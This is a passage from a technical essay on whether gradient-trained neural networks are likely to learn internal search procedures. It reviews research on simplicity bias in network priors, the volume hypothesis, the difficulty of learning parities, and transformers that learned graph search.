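The choice of description language matters here, as it did for program length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that any probability distribution corresponds to a language that gives likelier things shorter descriptions. We could give each function a codeword of $-\log_2P(f)$ bits, which is 2 bits for OR in the example above and 3 bits for $x_1$. In that language every network favours simple functions, because the functions it is most likely to produce have the shortest codewords. The measured bias is informative only because Valle Pérez and colleagues used a standard compressor instead of building one from $P(f)$.

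A common defence of Kolmogorov complexity is that switching programming languages changes it by at most a constant. Sterkenburg replies that this constant depends on the two languages, and that for any particular string the difference can be arbitrarily large. He applies the criticism to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), in which Mingard, Rees, Valle Pérez and Louis report that $P(f)$ follows $2^{-\tilde K(f)}$ and compare networks to the idealised learner of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the match with Lempel-Ziv interesting and possibly significant, but sees no reason to take it as a sign of a universal kind of simplicity.

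Part of the finding survives this criticism. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for a function and how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. These also tracked $P(f)$, although they did not agree perfectly with each other. So the bias isn't an artefact of one compressor, but it need not extend to every kind of short description either. The function that maps nine-cell mazes to their shortest routes has a short description as a breadth-first search. Lempel-Ziv looks for repeated patterns in the list of answers and would not discover the search. A measured bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity is therefore not evidence that networks favour functions with short search programs. (Whether training favours short programs is a separate question, for a later section.)

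### A proof for a single unit

Mingard and colleagues proved that a bias exists for a single unit. Their unit has $n$ binary inputs and no added constant, and it outputs 1 for $t$ of the $2^n$ possible input combinations. If the distribution of the weights is symmetric around zero, every value of $t$ from 0 to $2^n-1$ has the same probability, $2^{-n}$.

The table above is the case $n=2$. Constant 0 has $t=0$, two functions have $t=1$, two have $t=2$, and OR has $t=3$. Each of these four groups has a total probability of 1/4. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. Each of the $2^n$ sign choices gives a different $t$, and the symmetry makes all the choices equally likely.

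An even spread over $t$ is very uneven over functions, because far more functions have a middling $t$ than an extreme one. With seven inputs, constant 0 gets a probability of 1/128. The seven functions with a single 1 share another 1/128, which is 1/896 each on average. Functions with about as many 1s as 0s are much more numerous, so each usually gets far less. Mingard and colleagues call lopsided functions, which give one answer much more often than the other, low-entropy. Entropy is zero for a function that always gives the same answer and highest for one that splits its inputs evenly. Very lopsided functions also have short logical formulas, so the theorem implies a bias towards simple functions.

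Lopsidedness is only part of the explanation. Among the functions that output 1 for exactly half of the inputs, the most probable were the seven that copy one input bit and ignore the others. They have the highest possible entropy but are very simple.

The theorem does not hold if the inputs are $-1$ and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Opposite inputs then always get opposite labels, so the unit outputs 1 for exactly half of all inputs and the bias towards lopsided functions disappears. The bias returns when the network has more layers.

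### What extra width does to the odds

Making a network more flexible doesn't make every function less likely, because the network doesn't share its probability evenly among the functions it can express. A single unit with seven inputs can express at most $2^{49}$ functions, whereas a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units can express all $2^{128}$. Mingard and colleagues sampled both and found a stronger bias towards simple functions in the more expressive network. Nearly all the functions that the hidden layer adds are complex, and they are among the least probable.

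Once a network can express every function of seven yes-or-no inputs, widening it adds no new functions, but its prior over those functions approaches a limit. The output is a sum of contributions from all the units in the last hidden layer, and engineers usually scale the starting weights so that the sum doesn't grow with the number of units. The central limit theorem says that sums of many small random contributions tend towards a Gaussian. As the layers become infinitely wide, it applies to the outputs for any set of inputs taken together, and the limiting prior is called a Gaussian process. This prior depends on the correlation between the outputs for each pair of inputs, which is determined by the architecture and the variances of the starting weights and no longer depends on the width.

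For example, take two inputs and suppose that the sign of each output gives its label. If the outputs have correlation $\rho$, the two labels agree with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

For $\rho=0.9$, the probability that both inputs get the same label is 86 per cent, or 43 per cent for each of the two labellings that do this. The two mixed labellings have a probability of 7 per cent each. In the limit, adding more units to the network does not change these figures.

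Real networks have a finite width, so Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the Gaussian process approximation on a network with two hidden layers of 784 units. They drew its weights at random ten million times and recorded how it labelled ten images of handwritten digits each time. The frequencies of the labellings agreed very closely with the probabilities given by the Gaussian process. The researchers also argue that once a network can express every function on its inputs, adding parameters should not change $P(f)$ much.

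So widening a network does not lower the prior probability of the functions it already favoured. Width by itself should therefore neither lower nor raise the prior probability of the functions that an optimiser might compute. But the result covers only which functions networks with random weights compute. Width could still affect which algorithm computes a given function, for instance by giving a route search more room for intermediate results.

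### Depth and the size of the weights

Depth does change the prior, because each layer changes the correlations that it passes on. For very wide ReLU layers without added constants, a correlation of $\cos\varphi$ becomes

$$\frac{\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\pi}$$

after one more layer. This is always at least as large as the correlation that went in. Other nonlinear rules can have the opposite effect. The tanh rule squeezes each sum smoothly into the range from $-1$ to 1. With very large weights, nearly every unit ends up close to one of these extremes, and a correlation of $\rho$ falls to $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. The table follows one pair of inputs through each kind of network. The ReLU pair starts uncorrelated, like $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the one-unit example, and the tanh pair starts out very similar.

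| Hidden layers | ReLU: correlation | ReLU: labels agree | tanh, very large weights: correlation | tanh: labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.90 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 60% | 0.71 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 66% | 0.51 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 74% | 0.22 | 57% |
| 8 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.04 | 51% |

In the ReLU network, unrelated inputs become more likely to get the same label as layers are added. Mingard and colleagues prove that, at infinite width and without added constants, another ReLU layer never raises the average entropy of the functions and usually lowers it. With enough layers, each of the two constant functions has a probability of nearly one half. Adding a large random constant to each unit has a similar effect, because a large positive or negative constant outweighs the input's contribution.

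In the tanh network, even very similar inputs can get unrelated labels. Physicists call this the chaotic regime, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* describes how the simplicity bias fades in this regime as the network gets deeper. The paper also proves that the prior is uniform in the fully chaotic limit. Every label is then an independent coin toss, and each of the $2^{128}$ functions on seven inputs has a probability of $2^{-128}$. A learner with this prior can't generalise, just as the learner that gave equal probability to all 256 oatmeal functions couldn't.

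Greg Yang and Hadi Salman reported in 2019 that some networks seemed to have no bias. Mingard and colleagues traced this to settings deep in the chaotic regime. ReLU networks are not chaotic in the same way. If a ReLU network has no added constants, multiplying all its weights by ten multiplies the output by a positive number, which keeps the output's sign and therefore every label the same.

The tanh case shows the difference between expressivity and odds more clearly than any other result here. A Gaussian gives some probability to every region of weight space whatever its variance, so changing the variance doesn't change the set $\mathcal F$ of functions a tanh network can express. But it may change the probability of a particular function in $\mathcal F$ by many orders of magnitude. With small starting weights, the network can be strongly biased towards simple functions, while with very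 large weights and many layers it has almost no bias.

In 2024, Teney and colleagues found that randomly initialised networks compute very simple functions, as Scherlis and Belrose report in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney's team attributes this simplicity bias to ReLU and similar standard activation functions. In follow-up work in 2025, the team argued that ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.

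### From a favourable prior to good predictions

Valle Pérez and colleagues believe that the simplicity bias is the main reason why networks generalise, and they support this with a theorem. Suppose a learner draws functions from the posterior, and let $\epsilon$ be its expected error on new examples. Under the PAC-Bayes theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples,

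$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

The important quantity is $P(U)$, the total prior of the functions that fit the training data. With a uniform prior and two possible labels, $P(U)=2^{-m}$. For large $m$, the theorem then guarantees only that the error is at most about 50 per cent, which guessing also achieves.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used the Gaussian process to estimate $P(U)$ for 10,000 images of handwritten digits, with the ten digits sorted into two groups. For a convolutional network, the theorem guaranteed an error of at most 13.4 per cent, and the actual error was 2.3 per cent. That bound corresponds to a $P(U)$ of around $10^{-620}$, far larger than the value of about $10^{-3010}$ under a uniform prior. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the bound was 48.5 per cent, barely better than guessing, although the actual error was 32.0 per cent.

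As the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones, $P(U)$ fell by many orders of magnitude, and both the guarantee and the actual error got worse. This helps to explain how one network can memorise random labels and also generalise from true ones. The functions that fit random labels have extremely low priors, but no function with a higher prior fits those labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think this kind of explanation leaves a gap. In classical learning theory, if a learner chooses from a sufficiently limited class of models, its training error is provably a good guide to its error on new data, whatever the data are like. The researchers know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. The PAC-Bayes theorem doesn't fill the gap, because it holds for any prior and simplicity isn't part of it. Its guarantee is strong only if the prior gives high probability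 to functions that fit the real labels. The prior might do so because the world is simple, because people collect and organise data in ways that put simple patterns into them, or because certain kinds of data happen to suit certain networks. Teney's results best fit the last explanation.

The objection is sound, but it concerns why the bias is useful and doesn't affect the evidence that the bias exists. To estimate the odds of a learned optimiser, we need to know what a network's prior favours, whether or not that preference is a good one. But without an explanation of why the bias is useful, we can't infer that the prior favours search just because networks generalise well and search is often a compact solution that works on new problems.

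### One in 10 to the power of 360 million

For real language models, nobody can measure $P(f)$ by drawing random weights and waiting for the same function to appear twice. Scherlis and Belrose instead start from a network that has already been through training and estimate how much of weight space around it behaves almost identically. Their largest example is Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimate the probability of drawing a network in this region from the initialisation distribution at about

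$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times10^{8}}},$$

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. Spread over all the parameters, that is about 12 factors of ten for each.

The method picks random directions from the trained weights and moves along each one until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. Scherlis and Belrose use these distances to estimate the region's volume, weighted by the initialisation distribution. The region extends much further in some directions than in others, and its volume depends heavily on the longest directions, which random sampling nearly always misses. The simplest version of the estimate is therefore likely to be too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by favouring directions in which the model's behaviour changes slowly, which they identify from records kept by Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. This raises the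 estimate, but they say it is still unclear how close it is to the true volume.

The figure also depends on what counts as almost identical. Scherlis and Belrose allow a difference of 0.01 nats, a small amount on a standard scale for comparing probability predictions, and measure it on only 20 passages of text. Their results suggest that a limit ten times looser would multiply the probability by roughly $10^{15{,}000{,}000}$. They also count only the weight settings they can reach from the trained network in a straight line without exceeding the limit. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections gives a network elsewhere in weight space that computes the same function, and the count may miss such copies. Because the figure allows small differences and may omit these copies, it is not $P(f)$ itself.

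Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute figures. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, and rewarded one for bad answers in the way Tom Goldstein and colleagues had. That network generalised worse and ended up with the smaller estimated volume. Its volume was larger earlier in training, and fell below the other's only after about 30,000 steps, when the network began to overfit.

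Training produced Pythia despite its tiny prior probability, because the prior describes blind drawing, whereas training uses the data to rule out nearly all other functions. A function's posterior depends on its prior relative to the combined prior of the other functions that fit the data, and the prior's absolute size has almost no bearing on it. If a function has a prior of $10^{-360{,}000{,}000}$ and all the other functions that fit the data have a combined prior of $10^{-360{,}000{,}003}$, its posterior is 99.9 per cent. If their combined prior were $10^{-359{,}999{,}997}$, its posterior would be only 0.1 per cent.

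The same applies to optimisers. It is no argument against a learned optimiser that random weights would almost never produce one, since random weights would almost never produce a table of the right answers either. The relevant comparison is between the ways of fitting the data. Let $Z$ be the set of weight settings that fit the training data and $A$, as before, the set of settings that run an optimiser. For a learner that draws from the posterior, the probability of ending up with an optimiser is

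$$\frac{\tilde P(A\cap Z)}{\tilde P(Z)}.$$

The experiments of Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues can't determine this ratio, because $P(f)$ combines the weight settings that search with those that use a table. Local volumes might help to separate the two if researchers had two networks that compute the same function, one by searching and the other by using a table. They could then compare the volume of weight space around each network.

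## What gradient descent adds to the architecture's bias

That ratio holds for a learner that samples from the posterior. If gradient descent reached each parameter setting that fits the data about as often as random sampling does, the architecture's prior and the data would determine the odds of a learned optimiser. Otherwise, the odds also depend on reachability, or how easily training can reach a given setting.

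### One unit and one example

The single unit with two inputs shows how much the training procedure can matter. It outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is positive, and its only training example is $(1,1)$ with the label 1. A standard loss for this example, $\ln(1+e^{-(w_1+w_2)})$, depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step of gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount and their difference stays the same.

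Suppose the weights start at 0.5 and $-1.1$. Their sum is negative, so the unit gets the example wrong. Once both have risen by slightly more than 0.3, to about 0.8 and $-0.8$, the unit fits the example by outputting $x_1$. If training continues until both have risen by 1.2, to 1.7 and 0.1, the unit computes OR.

Half of all starting points fit the example before any training. If training stops at the first fit, these points don't move, and they compute the three fitting functions in the same proportions as the posterior. The other half stop when the sum of the weights is just above zero, with one weight positive and the other negative, so the unit copies a single input. If training continues indefinitely, both weights become positive from any starting point.

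| Function | Random drawing | Gradient descent, stopped at the first fit | Gradient descent, continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

The architecture, the data and the distribution of starting weights are the same in all three columns. Gradient descent can favour OR either more or less strongly than random drawing does, depending on when it stops.

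### The volume hypothesis

Mingard and colleagues looked for such differences in standard networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), they estimated $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$, the probability that a network trained by SGD to zero error on $S$ computes $f$, and compared it with the Bayesian posterior probability of $f$. The two correlated well. A tiny fraction of functions had most of the posterior probability, and SGD mostly found functions from that fraction. They concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and is not the main source of a network's inductive bias, though they allowed for second-order differences between training methods.

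In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients. One of their methods, guess-and-check, draws uniformly random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. They reported that generalisation did not depend strongly on the training method, and proposed what became known as the volume hypothesis: weight settings that generalise well fill much more of the low-loss region than those that generalise badly, so almost any method of finding a low loss will find a network that generalises well.

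Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny training sets. With two equally likely labels, a random guess fits 16 examples about once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and found that the agreement depended on the starting weights. It trained 2,000 copies of a small convolutional network to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 images. With starting weights drawn evenly between $-1$ and 1, as in Chiang's experiments, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess-and-check 82.8 per cent. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guess-and-check stayed about the same. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once every training image is classified correctly. The gradients then almost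 vanish and training stalls, much as in the middle column of the table above.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted all 16 images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Peleg and Hein infer that the networks SGD finds occupy only a small volume among those that fit the data. They also criticise the earlier evidence from Mingard and colleagues because it relies on an approximation that requires infinitely wide networks.

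Wider networks generalised better under SGD, but guess-and-check did about equally well at every width, and the chance that a random network fitted the data didn't change either. So the benefit of width came from training. Extra depth made guess-and-check worse and left SGD either worse or unchanged, which suggests that the architecture was the cause. These experiments used at most 32 training images, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general. In contrast to these results, Alexander and colleagues prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that for matrix factorisation, a simple and standard test case, guess-and-check generalises better as depth increases and worse as width increases.

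Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the volume hypothesis in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of weight space has a given training loss and test accuracy. Across four tasks, typical networks with a low training loss generally did at least as well on test data as networks trained with SGD. Their advantage over SGD was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it faded at a width of 1,000 units. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had already found very high test accuracy in typical networks that fitted a small dataset of points arranged in spirals.

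### Counting networks with binary weights

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, proposed that the two groups disagreed because they used different amounts of data. To test this, Pakman et al. needed to measure typical fitting networks at sizes that guess-and-check can't reach. They used networks whose weights can only be $-1$ or $1$, which makes the number of possible networks finite. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so it has $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings.

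Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of settings that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. Nobody can count these one by one, so Pakman and colleagues estimated $g$ with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It begins by assuming that $g$ is the same everywhere and then takes a random walk through weight space. At each step, it proposes flipping a few weights, which would change the counts from $(A,Q)$ to $(A',Q')$, and accepts the change with probability

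$$\min\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right).$$

The algorithm then multiplies the estimate for the current pair of counts by a factor greater than 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there. The walk visits common pairs often at first, so their estimates grow until it visits all pairs about equally often. This happens only when the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. The algorithm then makes the factor smaller and repeats the process to refine the estimates.

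Among settings that get every training image right, the value of $Q$ with the largest $g$ is the accuracy of a typical fitting network. The number of these settings falls so steeply on either side of the peak that a randomly drawn fitting network would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. Each pair in the table below gives this typical accuracy, then the average accuracy after gradient descent on the full training set, both as percentages. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, with ten categories each.

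| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

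For the base model on MNIST, gradient descent's lead shrinks from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training procedure matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

The trend is less clear than this summary suggests. The gap narrowed between 30 and 300 examples in every case, but between 300 and 600 it widened for the deeper network on MNIST. When the researchers trained on small batches instead of the full set, the gap widened slightly in three of the six cases. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both accuracies rise. On MNIST, the typical base network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. By this measure, the gap narrowed only on Fashion-MNIST.

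The amount of data doesn't fully explain the earlier disagreement either. Pakman and colleagues place Yang's experiments in the "high sample regime", but Yang's MNIST experiment used only 250 training images. With 300 images, Pakman's typical networks were still 8 to 17 points behind gradient descent. Yang's network had 362 weights, so the number of weights per example may matter more than the number of examples.

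Scale limits all of these results. Pakman's largest network had 151,862 weights, and its longest run took 645 hours. Pakman and colleagues say that their binary networks differ from ordinary ones and that they don't aim to model large-scale training. Nobody has made the same measurement for a language model.

Even equal test accuracy would not show that sampling and training find the same kind of network. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. After memorising new, noisy data, networks sampled from typical regions of weight space kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, dropped to about 75 per cent. Their weight matrices also differed. Test accuracy can therefore hide differences in how a network stores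 what it has learned, though these results don't show that the networks used different algorithms. None of these experiments measured the volume of weight space occupied by networks that search, which is the relevant volume for learned optimisers.

### Simple statistics first

Gradient descent also learns some patterns before others. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea that networks first pick up simple statistics of their inputs, such as the average brightness of each pixel, and only later the relations among many pixels. The researchers edited images of one class so that the distribution of values at each pixel matched that of another class. An edited picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, with slightly different colours. But between roughly steps 16 and 4,096 of training, image classifiers tended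 to assign the edited images to the class whose pixel statistics they matched, and this effect peaked around step 512.

Belrose and colleagues also generated images that matched the real classes only in their averages and in the correlations between pairs of pixels. The networks classified these images well early in training but got worse later, as they came to rely on more complex patterns. Pythia language models' loss on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens similarly fell and then rose early in training, but it fell again later.

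This order makes sense because gradient descent follows the slope of the loss. A simple statistic that predicts the label reduces the loss immediately, so gradient descent uses it. A rule that depends on many inputs at once may not reduce the loss until most of its parts are in place. Gradient descent can assemble a search procedure gradually if parts of it reduce the loss before the whole procedure works, but otherwise it may never begin to learn the procedure.

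### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is the extreme case of a rule without useful parts. The label is whether the number of 1s in a secret subset of the $n$ input bits is odd or even. There are $2^n$ subsets, and so $2^n$ possible targets. If the subset has three bits, knowing two of them doesn't help predict the label, because the third can still make the number of 1s odd or even.

Expressing a parity is easy. If $s$ is the number of 1s in the subset, then

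$$s-2\max(0,s-1)+2\max(0,s-2)-2\max(0,s-3)+\cdots$$

runs through 0, 1, 0, 1 as $s$ increases. Each term needs one ReLU unit, so a subset of 30 bits takes a single hidden layer of 30 units.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah showed in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that gradients nevertheless carry almost no information about which parity is the target. To see why, write the labels as 1 and $-1$ and let $\chi_h(x)$ be the label that subset $h$ gives to input $x$. If the inputs are uniformly random, two different parities agree on exactly half of them, so

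$$\mathbb E[\chi_h(x)\chi_{h'}(x)]=0\quad\text{whenever } h\neq h'.$$

For a network $f_\theta$ with squared loss $\tfrac12\mathbb E[(f_\theta(x)-\chi_h(x))^2]$, the slope with respect to one weight $\theta_j$ is

$$\mathbb E[f_\theta(x)\,u(x)]-\mathbb E[\chi_h(x)\,u(x)],\qquad u(x)=\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

Only the second term depends on the target. It measures how well $u$ correlates with the secret parity, and one function can't correlate strongly with many parities that are uncorrelated with each other. By Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras' theorem for functions, the squares of these correlations over all $2^n$ targets add up to $\mathbb E[u(x)^2]$. The average square is therefore

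$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_h\bigl(\mathbb E[\chi_h(x)\,u(x)]\bigr)^2=\frac{\mathbb E[u(x)^2]}{2^n}.$$

If $u$ has a typical size of 1, the part of the slope that depends on the target is typically about $2^{-n/2}$. This is about 1 in 33,000 for 30 bits and $10^{-15}$ for 100 bits, which is far below the relative precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Estimating the slope from $B$ examples also adds random error of around $1/\sqrt B$, so the signal is detectable only once $B$ is comparable to $2^n$, the number of possible inputs. With far fewer examples, gradient descent makes almost the same updates whatever the secret subset is. Extra width doesn't help much, because the bound applies to each weight separately, and the network would need exponentially many weights to make up for an exponentially small signal.

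Other algorithms can learn parities from few examples, because each labelled example gives one equation about the secret subset. For instance, if the input $(1,1,0)$ has an odd label, exactly one of the first two bits is in the subset. Slightly more than $n$ random examples usually determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds it quickly. So gradient descent can be unable to learn a parity even when the parity is compact and, in principle, easy to learn from examples.

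### Sparse parities and worked steps

The obstacle shrinks if the subset is known to be small. With 50 bits and a subset of three, there are only 19,600 candidates, so by the same argument the typical signal can be as large as $1/\sqrt{19{,}600}$, or 1 in 140. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) summarises experiments from 2022 in which Barak and colleagues trained standard networks on such sparse parities. For a subset of $k$ bits out of $n$, the networks learned the rule abruptly after about $n^{O(k)}$ steps. Before that, training had slowly amplified the signal from the right bits, with no visible change in the loss.

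Paren's own experiments use subsets of about half the bits. An ordinary multilayer network trained on 8,000 examples reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 inputs, so the network generalised from about an eighth of them to the rest. With ten times as many examples, it learned 22-bit parities.

A transformer also learned 16-bit parities from 8,000 examples, but when training was fixed at 10,000 steps, more data made it worse. For 18 bits, its test accuracy was 75.7 per cent with 8,000 examples and 50.1 per cent with 80,000. With 80,000 examples, its training accuracy was only 50.6 per cent, so the problem was slow optimisation. When Paren let the number of steps grow with the dataset, the transformer learned the 18-bit parity perfectly from 80,000 examples. Training first on a tenth of the data and then on all of it also helped. Paren credits Liu and colleagues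 with a detailed explanation of why small datasets can speed up learning, based on repetition and accidental patterns in the sample.

When the labels were noisy, the transformer was less likely than the multilayer network to memorise wrong answers, but it had more trouble with parities of many bits. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, a different learning rate and more safeguards against overfitting.

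Another of Paren's experiments is closer to the question of learned optimisers. The inputs contained one parity that always predicted the label and five shorter ones that were each right 60 per cent of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks reached about 99.9 per cent training accuracy. But when the perfect parity had ten or more bits and the weak ones had four or six, neither network learned to use the perfect parity properly. Both fit the training data another way and did badly on new examples.

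Supervised intermediate steps can remove the obstacle. Suppose the training data include the running parity after each bit. If bit $j$ is in the subset, the running parity flips when $x_j=1$; otherwise, it stays the same. The learner needs only a few examples to tell which rule applies, because the right one always matches and the wrong one matches half the time. For 30 bits, the learner faces 30 such choices instead of one choice among a billion subsets. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved a general version of this in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022). However, someone has to supply the correct intermediate steps. This suggests that training on text that records how people explore options and backtrack could make a search procedure much easier to learn than training on final answers alone.

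### A network that can learn anything

How hard parity is to learn depends on the details of training. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in *On the universality of deep learning* (2020) that SGD can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities, if the designer can choose the network and its starting weights. Their network is of manageable size, and its starting weights encode the efficient algorithm. Each training step writes information about an example into other weights, and the network runs the algorithm on the stored information.

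This works only because SGD can compute each step from a single example. The gradient from one example can reveal that example, but averaging gradients over a very large batch obscures the individual details. Abbe and Sandon also prove that training with such averaged gradients and a modest amount of noise fails to learn parities from any starting weights.

So there is no general theorem that gradient training can't find a complicated algorithm. But their construction puts the learning algorithm into the network before training starts, much as the universal recurrent network of Bournez and colleagues must be given a description of the search in its input. Engineers start from random weights, so the theorem is weak evidence about the odds that ordinary training will find an optimiser.

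### Learning to search a graph

Saparov and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can produce a search procedure. They trained small transformers from scratch on graph problems. Each input lists a graph's connections, a starting point and a goal, and the network has to name the next point on a route to the goal. A program can generate as many problems as training needs, so a shortage of data can't explain a failure.

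The choice of training problems made a large difference. Randomly generated graphs mostly contain short routes, and a network can often do well on them without looking far ahead. The transformers learned to search when trained on a more balanced mix, with enough problems that required a long look ahead. Saparov and colleagues then traced the computations inside the trained networks and found the route-joining method described earlier. Gradient descent had produced this search algorithm without the researchers programming it into the weights. Training can therefore end in $A$ if we count finding a route as optimisation, although comparing routes by length would be a clearer case.

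The networks had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew. Neither adding parameters nor training the models to write out their search step by step solved the problem. Saparov and colleagues take this to suggest that scale alone will not give models robust search abilities. That is a long extrapolation from small transformers trained on a single task. Large language models train on much more varied data, including worked solutions, and often receive further training that rewards correct answers. Still, the result is good evidence that training may fail to find a search algorithm even when the network has enough capacity for one.

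The 2025 study by Ye and colleagues offers one explanation for such failures. When most training graphs were within their simplified transformer's limit of $3^L$ steps for $L$ layers, gradient descent learned the exact algorithm. When too many exceeded it, the network learned a shortcut based on how many connections each point has, which is often right because points with many connections are more likely to belong to the same connected part of the graph. After the graphs that exceeded the limit were removed from the training data, both simplified and standard transformers learned the algorithm instead.

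## Whether training pressures favour a search procedure

Saparov and colleagues' transformers learned to search because their training problems rewarded looking far ahead. The networks were expressive enough to search, but it was the choice of problems that made them likely to learn to do so. Hubinger and colleagues propose several reasons why training on other tasks might favour networks that search over networks that use tables or rules of thumb, along with some features of training that would have the opposite effect. They give theoretical arguments and no experiments, because they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

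### Varied tasks

Search has no advantage on some tasks. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network that learns the game does not need to look ahead. Search is more useful in chess and Go, and the best programs for both games had a tree search built in when Hubinger and colleagues wrote.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that optimisation can happen either during training, which tunes the network in advance, or when the network works out a good answer to a particular case. Training has to find weights that suit every case, whereas the network only has to deal with the current one. The more the cases differ, the less training can tune the network for each one. The paper compares this to evolution, which gave plants fairly simple fixed responses but gave some animals brains that can find good actions in situations their ancestors never met.

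A toy model makes the argument precise. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so 10 bits pick out one candidate from 1,024. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, and there are $N$ kinds of case. The network supplies $x$ bits of its own on each case, and training has to spend $f(x)$ bits to build a network that can do this. The remaining $P-f(x)$ bits go into tuning, shared equally among the $N$ kinds. Training then chooses

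$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right],\qquad f(x)\le P.$$

The paper does not specify $f$. As an example, let $f(x)=x^2$ and $P=100$. The expression in brackets then has a slope of $1-2x/N$, which is zero at $x=N/2$, and the budget limits $x$ to 10.

| Kinds of case, $N$ | Best $x$ | Tuning per kind | Total per case | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
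| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

With two kinds of case, the network does about 2 per cent of the work itself, and with forty it does all of it.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that each kind of case needs a completely different policy. If the forty kinds fall into two groups, and tuning for one kind works for its whole group, then $N$ is effectively 2 and the best $x$ drops back to 1.

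The model also assumes that the effort needed to build a search, $f(x)$, doesn't depend on $N$. A reader of an early online version called this "blatantly false". Efficient search usually relies on knowledge of the domain, and many problems that are hard in general become easy once a program can use their structure. If training has to supply such knowledge for each kind of case, $f(x)$ rises with $N$. Suppose it is $Nx^2/10$. The best $x$ is then 5 whether $N$ is 2, 10 or 40, so more variety no longer favours more search. One of the paper's authors replied that environments differ more in how much optimisation they need than in how hard it is to build an optimiser. The reader had the opposite intuition, and neither offered evidence.

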